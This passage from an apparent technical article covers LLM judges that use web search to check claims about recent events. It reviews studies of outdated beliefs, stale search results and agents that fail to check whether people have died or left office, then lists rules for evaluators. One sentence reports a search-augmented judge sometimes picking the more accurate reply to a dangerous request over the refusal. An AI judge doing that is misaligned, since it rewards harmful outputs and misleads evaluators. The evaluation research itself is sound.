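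The judge would probably abstain even more often on true claims. It can use general knowledge to reject the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, but not to confirm that the theme of the forum's 2024 meeting was "Rebuilding Trust". Dropping the ungraded answers and averaging the rest can therefore be misleading. In the example with 100 answers, the only verdicts left are five correct rejections, so a model that was right 80% of the time would score zero. The evaluator should report the number of "cannot verify" replies next to the score and have someone check at least a random sample of them.

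A judge also has to recognize when to abstain. Guo and colleagues started with 20 events and topics in the news after October 2023. GPT-4o-mini reported reliable knowledge of 12 of them, including the California wildfires and the Jeffrey Epstein files. It knew these subjects from earlier years, but not necessarily the latest developments. A judge may make the same mistake when a fact has changed and it knows the older answer. Stating the cutoff in the prompt may help, but the evaluator can also compare dates in ordinary code and send every question about a period after the cutoff to be checked.

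A check is worth paying for if accepting answers unchecked would lead to mistakes often enough. If a check costs $2 and a wrong verdict does $20 of damage, checking saves money when the chance of error is above 10%. At the 20% error rate in the example, accepting an answer unchecked costs $4 on average, so the evaluator should pay for the check. If the graded model were right about recent events 95% of the time, accepting an answer unchecked would cost $1 on average, so skipping the check would be cheaper even though the evaluator would occasionally accept an invented answer.

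## Giving the judge search

A judge with a web search tool can look up recent facts itself, so a person doesn't have to make every check. In RealFactBench, GPT-4o's fact-checking scores rose sharply with search, although the study's design left it unclear how much of the rise was due to search. But the judge still relies on outdated knowledge to decide what to look up and which pages to believe.

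### From claims to verdict

Suppose a judge with a 2022 knowledge cutoff is grading an answer in December 2026. The question is who coaches a football team, and the candidate answer is "C. He replaced B in 2023 and won the league two years later." A search-based judge typically works in five steps, and an outdated belief can cause an error at each step.

The judge begins by splitting the answer into claims that make sense on their own: "C coaches the team", "C replaced B in 2023" and "C won the league in 2025". To do this, it has to replace words like "he" with names. If the answer said only that "the coach" won the league in 2025, an outdated judge might fill in B's name. It would then look up "B won the league in 2025", correctly find it false and mark the graded model down for a claim it never made.

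Next, the judge decides which claims to check. It may skip claims that seem possible to settle from memory, including those that seem clearly false. For example, ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro, an error the Tow Center attributed to the lack of a search.

When a judge writes its own search queries, its outdated beliefs can shape them. A judge that believes B is the coach may search for "B coach 2022" and find pages that support this. Phukan and colleagues recorded a similar problem when they asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to suggest guest curators for a vintage car show. The model searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025", although its prompt stated the current date. Iskenderian, who made parts for hot rods, had died on February 4, 2026. All five results predated his death and described his recent birthdays, so the model recommended him as a "living legend".

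The fourth step is to weigh the sources. A search for the coach might return a 2022 profile of B, an undated club page that names B, and a match report from last week that names C. Undated pages are a particular problem. In another test by Phukan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 found an undated government page that listed Mamata Banerjee as chief minister of West Bengal. She had left office on May 9, 2026, but the model recommended her as a sitting chief minister. A source can also be too new if the coach changed after the model being judged gave its answer.

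Finally, the judge may still follow its old belief when it gives its verdict. Qwen3.7-Max retrieved a Wikipedia passage stating that Viktor Orbán had been Hungary's prime minister "from 2010 to 2026", but still listed him as the current prime minister.

### Adding a fact-checker to a judge

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in 2024. It splits a long answer into individual facts, rewrites each fact so it stands alone, drops the irrelevant ones and checks the rest against web search results.

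*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAFE for judges that pick the better of two answers. The system first asks a language model whether the answers contain facts that a web search could check. If they do, it splits each answer into facts, runs up to three searches per fact and marks each fact true or false. The judge then receives both answers with these marks and chooses one. The system can also run code to check programs and arithmetic. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary judge.

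To test the fact-checker, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two long answers to each of 100 questions, such as what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. They planted one to three errors in one of the answers by changing names, numbers or dates. Given a short prompt to pick the better answer, GPT-4o chose the unaltered one 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. Given the longer ArenaHard prompt, which includes instructions for the judge to write its own answer first, it chose correctly 78% of the time without tools and 80% with them. Human annotators who expressed a preference chose correctly 77% of the time.

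So a better prompt achieved most of what search did, but this probably wouldn't happen with recent events. GPT-4o's training data may well have included many of the facts that the researchers altered, and prompting the model to write its own answer would have elicited them. Such a prompt can't supply facts about events after the training cutoff, so search should help more there, but the experiment didn't test this.

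The extra steps around the search tool seem to matter as much as the tool. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without those steps, its choices didn't noticeably improve. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also often failed to reply in the required format. Newer models use tools much better than GPT-4o did, but an evaluator should still check that turning search on changes the verdicts.

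Results on other tasks were mixed. The fact-checker helped only slightly with short factual answers, where judges already did well. On general chat and safety questions, the system was at worst about two points less accurate than the ordinary judge. Sometimes it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one instead of the refusal. Running code raised accuracy on competition programming problems from 38% to 72% with the ArenaHard prompt, but lowered it by up to nine points on simple programming tasks. On a set of hard math problems, the ArenaHard judge without tools beat every version with them.

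The fact-checking prompt would cause trouble with recent events because it gives no current date and requires a verdict of true or false even if the search results don't settle the matter. A judge may then mark a claim false because its search found nothing, just as a judge without search may do so because the claim isn't in its stored knowledge.

The system also costs much more to run than an ordinary judge. For two answers with ten facts each, it makes at least 45 calls to a language model: two to assess the answers, two to split them, 20 to make the facts self-contained, 20 to check them and one to choose. It also runs up to 60 searches. An ordinary judge makes one call and no searches.

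### Changes that nobody asks about

This system checks every fact it extracts, but most agents (models that can use tools such as search) decide when to search. In BlindToChange, Phukan and colleagues tested whether agents notice a recent change that a request doesn't mention, though these agents were answering requests rather than judging answers.

The researchers took 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office from Wikidata, all between February and June 2026, after the latest knowledge cutoff that developers had reported for the eight tested models. For each event, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five requests to which the person would have been an obvious answer before the event. One request is for veteran British artists known for drawing on iPads whom a gallery could commission for a new work. David Hockney would have been the natural choice, but he died on June 11, 2026. An agent fails if it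 recommends him as though he were still available.

An agent might leave Hockney out by chance, so the researchers kept a request for a given agent only if the agent had recommended the person in all three of its attempts with search turned off. This selection makes the agent's score without search zero. With search on, the agent may still omit someone because it found other good names, so the scores could be somewhat too high. Each request also has a matching direct question, such as "Is David Hockney, the British painter and photographer, alive?"

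These are the results with each developer's own search tool:

| Agent | Death, asked directly, high effort | Death not mentioned, low effort | Death not mentioned, high effort | Departure not mentioned, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 30.0% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% | 85.7% |
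| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 58.5% | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 32.5% | 34.5% | 72.2% |

At high reasoning effort, every agent except MiMo-V2.5-Pro was right at least 96.5% of the time when asked directly whether someone had died. When the request didn't mention the death, accuracy fell by a median of 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. The median drops were smaller for departures from office, at 18.7 and 15.0 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to check whether someone still holds an office than whether they are still alive because office-holders change routinely.

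The researchers also ran all eight models with the same search tool, which let the researchers read every query. The prompt gave the current date and the model's cutoff, as a careful evaluator would for a judge, and told the model to search before answering if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. The median drop for deaths was still 42.5 points at low effort and 21.8 at high effort. An agent can follow the instruction only if it realizes that its answer depends on a fact that might have changed, such as Hockney being alive.

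Most of the failures occurred because the model never checked. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level that the researchers analyzed with the shared tool, at least 75% of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Qwen3.7-Max ran four searches about British artists and iPads, one of them naming Hockney, but never checked whether he was alive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether one veteran German filmmaker, Edgar Reitz, was still alive, then recommended another, Alexander Kluge, who had died in March. Failures on departures had more varied causes. Typically, about half occurred because the model didn't check whether the person was still in office, and the rest because it searched poorly or ignored what it had found.

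Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the requests involving deaths when set to low effort and 23% when set to high effort. When it searched at least twice, it got 79% right at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the other models. Across the models, higher effort cut the share of requests that failed for lack of a relevant search by 28.9 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points. Higher effort seems to have helped almost entirely by leading the models to search.

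### What this means for a judge

A judge has one advantage over these agents because the candidate answer gives it a claim to check. A claim such as "C coaches the team" works rather like a direct question, and a judge that looks it up will probably find the right answer.

The outdated answer "B" is harder to catch. It matches the judge's outdated knowledge, so neither the question nor the answer gives the judge a reason to search. If judges decide when to search, I expect search to prevent more false rejections than false acceptances.

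Claims that an answer only implies are even harder to check. An answer that suggests commissioning Hockney assumes he is alive but never says so, so the judge can't find that claim by splitting the answer into stated facts. It has to work out what the answer assumes. Phukan and colleagues warn that checking every assumption is a lot of work for an agent, because it must replace each person it rules out and then check the replacement too. A judge doesn't have to check replacements, because it grades a fixed list of names.

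A judge could save money by checking only facts that change often, but it would then miss deaths. A person is unlikely to die in any given month, but a death invalidates every recommendation that relies on that person. Phukan and colleagues therefore recommend considering both how likely an assumption is to have changed and how much the change would damage the answer.

The researchers' own judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was given the update in its instructions, such as the fact that Hockney had died, so it didn't have to recognize that its knowledge might be outdated. One of the researchers labeled 800 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed on 794. The judge only had to decide whether a response was consistent with one stated fact, not whether everyone else mentioned in it was alive. Still, the result is good evidence for supplying a known fact directly instead of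 relying on the judge to search for it.

### When the search results are out of date

A judge that searches may find outdated pages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studied how often such pages turn a right answer into a wrong one. It collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms, such as guidelines no longer recommending a treatment. The study tested models on answering questions, not grading answers.

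The first measure is the poisoning rate:

P = (right answers that become wrong with an outdated document) / (questions answered correctly without any document).

The rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four open-weight models and four subjects. But the prompt in these tests called the outdated document "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge, so the models were partly just following instructions. Tests with a neutral heading and no such instruction are a fairer guide to ordinary search. In those, the rates on medical questions were 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding only the instruction raised them to 66% and 75%. Telling a judge to trust its search results over its own knowledge could therefore cause new errors, mainly on facts that the judge already has right.

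Giving the models current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong on their own. The models evidently followed documents readily, whether or not the documents still applied.

The second measure tests whether a model can tell when a document applies. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a known date and showed models the same old document twice. In one prompt the current date fell before the reversal, and in the other it fell after. The applicability gap is

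G = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it is superseded).

A model that always follows the document gets 0, and one that switches correctly every time gets 1.

| Model | Dates only | Text states when the document stopped applying | Table states when it stopped applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
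| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Publication dates alone did little for any of the models, which isn't surprising, because a guideline from 2019 may still be in force. The larger models switched almost perfectly once the prompt stated when the old document had stopped applying, but that is a much easier task, since the model only has to compare two dates. For a judge, "B was coach until 2023" is therefore much better evidence than a page about B dated 2022.

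### Timestamps and the order of results

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when current and outdated passages appear together. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, generated 96,124 questions from the facts that had changed, and tested models on 10,000 of them. A right answer scored 1, "unsure" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

The standard prompt included today's date, the date each document last changed, and a request for an up-to-date answer. The researchers didn't report results without these lines, so we can't tell how much they help, but they weren't enough to stop outdated passages from causing errors. Given seven passages, one with the current answer and six that were irrelevant, Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.0%. When an outdated passage replaced one of the six, it scored 63.9%, and its share of wrong answers rose from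 4.6% to 15.9%.

Finding only outdated information was worse than not searching. With no passages, Llama 3.1 70B mostly replied that it was unsure and was wrong 28.6% of the time. With one outdated passage and one irrelevant one, it was wrong 83.1% of the time.

The order of the passages also mattered, and the best order depended on the model. These are the scores with one current and one outdated passage:

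| Model | Most relevant first | Newest first | Newest last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 83.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 55.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9% | 7.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 65.5% | 58.0% | 71.4% |

An evaluator can't simply put the newest result first, then, but has to test the order with the judge in question.

In a part of the study that came close to judging, Ouyang and colleagues showed models both passages and a response, and asked whether the response was the most current one that the documents supported. Llama 3.1 8B recognized outdated responses 58.5% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B only 41.3%, so Qwen accepted more than half of them even though the documents included the correction. Both are small models from 2024, and current judges would presumably do better.

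Filtering out old pages before the model sees them can also remove current ones. When the researchers made their search engine favor recent documents, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues had modest success with a ranking that combined relevance, recency and signs that a document had been replaced. It cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but by much less when they were missing, and wrong dates could make outdated documents rank higher.

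### Where newer models fail

Recent models still have trouble with conflicting pages. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts. With high reasoning effort, search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%.

To find out why the remaining answers were wrong, the researchers checked whether each model had retrieved the information it needed. They also reran it with only the right documents, and then with the other documents added back. This separates four kinds of failure:

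- **Query:** the model searched for the wrong thing, for example by adding the wrong year.
- **Retrieval:** the query was reasonable, but the search tool didn't return the answer.
- **Interpretation:** the model failed even when it had only the right documents, perhaps by misreading a table.
- **Distraction:** the model succeeded with only the right documents but failed when others were present.

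GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went wrong mainly after retrieval, most often because of distraction. The automatic diagnoses agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa = 0.93).

In BlindToChange, by contrast, agents failed mainly because they never searched for the change. The two findings are compatible because the questions differ. Someone who asks for "the latest" figure has already told the model what to look up, so the model only has to choose among the pages it finds. A judge will face both problems. It can get distracted when the question asks about a changing fact, and it can fail to search when the answer only assumes one.

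Hu and colleagues then tested which documents distract models most, using fixed sets of documents of similar length:

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the answer | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated documents | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target documents | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With redated and invented claims as well, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% |
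| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

An off-target document answers a slightly different question and is often newer than the right one. In one example, the question is who has won the most Album of the Year awards. According to a 2026 page, Taylor Swift has won the most "among artists". Audio engineers win the award too, so the page doesn't answer the question, even though it is true and recent. A judge that trusts the newest page would get this wrong.

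The models also relied heavily on documents' dates and web domains. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the domains of correct and unreliable ones. An old article republished under a new date could therefore fool a judge. Assessing each document before answering made GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B more accurate when they faced redated and invented claims, but slightly less accurate when they faced ordinary outdated and off-target pages.

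### Practical rules

No experiment here tests a judge with search on facts from after its training cutoff, so the rules below combine evidence from agents, answering models, and judges tested on older facts.

1. **Force a search for every claim that could have changed since the cutoff, including claims the judge believes.** Ordinary code should trigger the search, since agents that had instructions to search often didn't.
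2. **Turn hidden assumptions into direct questions.** If an answer recommends a person, the judge should look up "Is this person alive?" and, where it matters, "Does this person still hold the post?" Agents answered such questions very well.
3. **Put the date of the question in the query, and leave out the judge's own belief.** "Football team head coach December 2026" is better than "B coach". The evidence for this rule is only a few recorded failures, but following it costs nothing.
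4. **Record when each fact started and stopped being true.** A publication date is a poor substitute. If the sources don't give an end date, the judge should look for a successor.
5. **Allow "cannot verify".** Finding no page about a claim doesn't make it false, especially if the event happened yesterday.
6. **If the evaluator already knows the fact, put it in the prompt.** This is cheaper than search and leaves less room for error.

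Forcing the judge to search for every answer requires many searches when an evaluator grades many models. If ten models each answer 1,000 questions, a judge that runs three searches per answer runs 30,000 in total. Running the three searches once per question and reusing the results for all ten models takes 3,000. Claims that appear in only one model's answer still need their own searches.

Reusing results also makes scores easier to repeat. Web pages and search rankings change, so the same judge can reach a different verdict on the same answer a month later. Two models graded in different weeks might get different scores only because the judge found different pages. The search tool matters too, since Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside search tools than with its built-in one. An evaluator should save the queries, the pages and their dates, and report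 the search tool with the scores.

Saved search results go out of date, as any answer key does. Hu and colleagues reviewed the annotation errors in the questions they took from three existing benchmarks and found that 76% were answers that had changed since they were recorded. Before grading a new round of answers, the evaluator has to run the searches again for every fact that could have changed.
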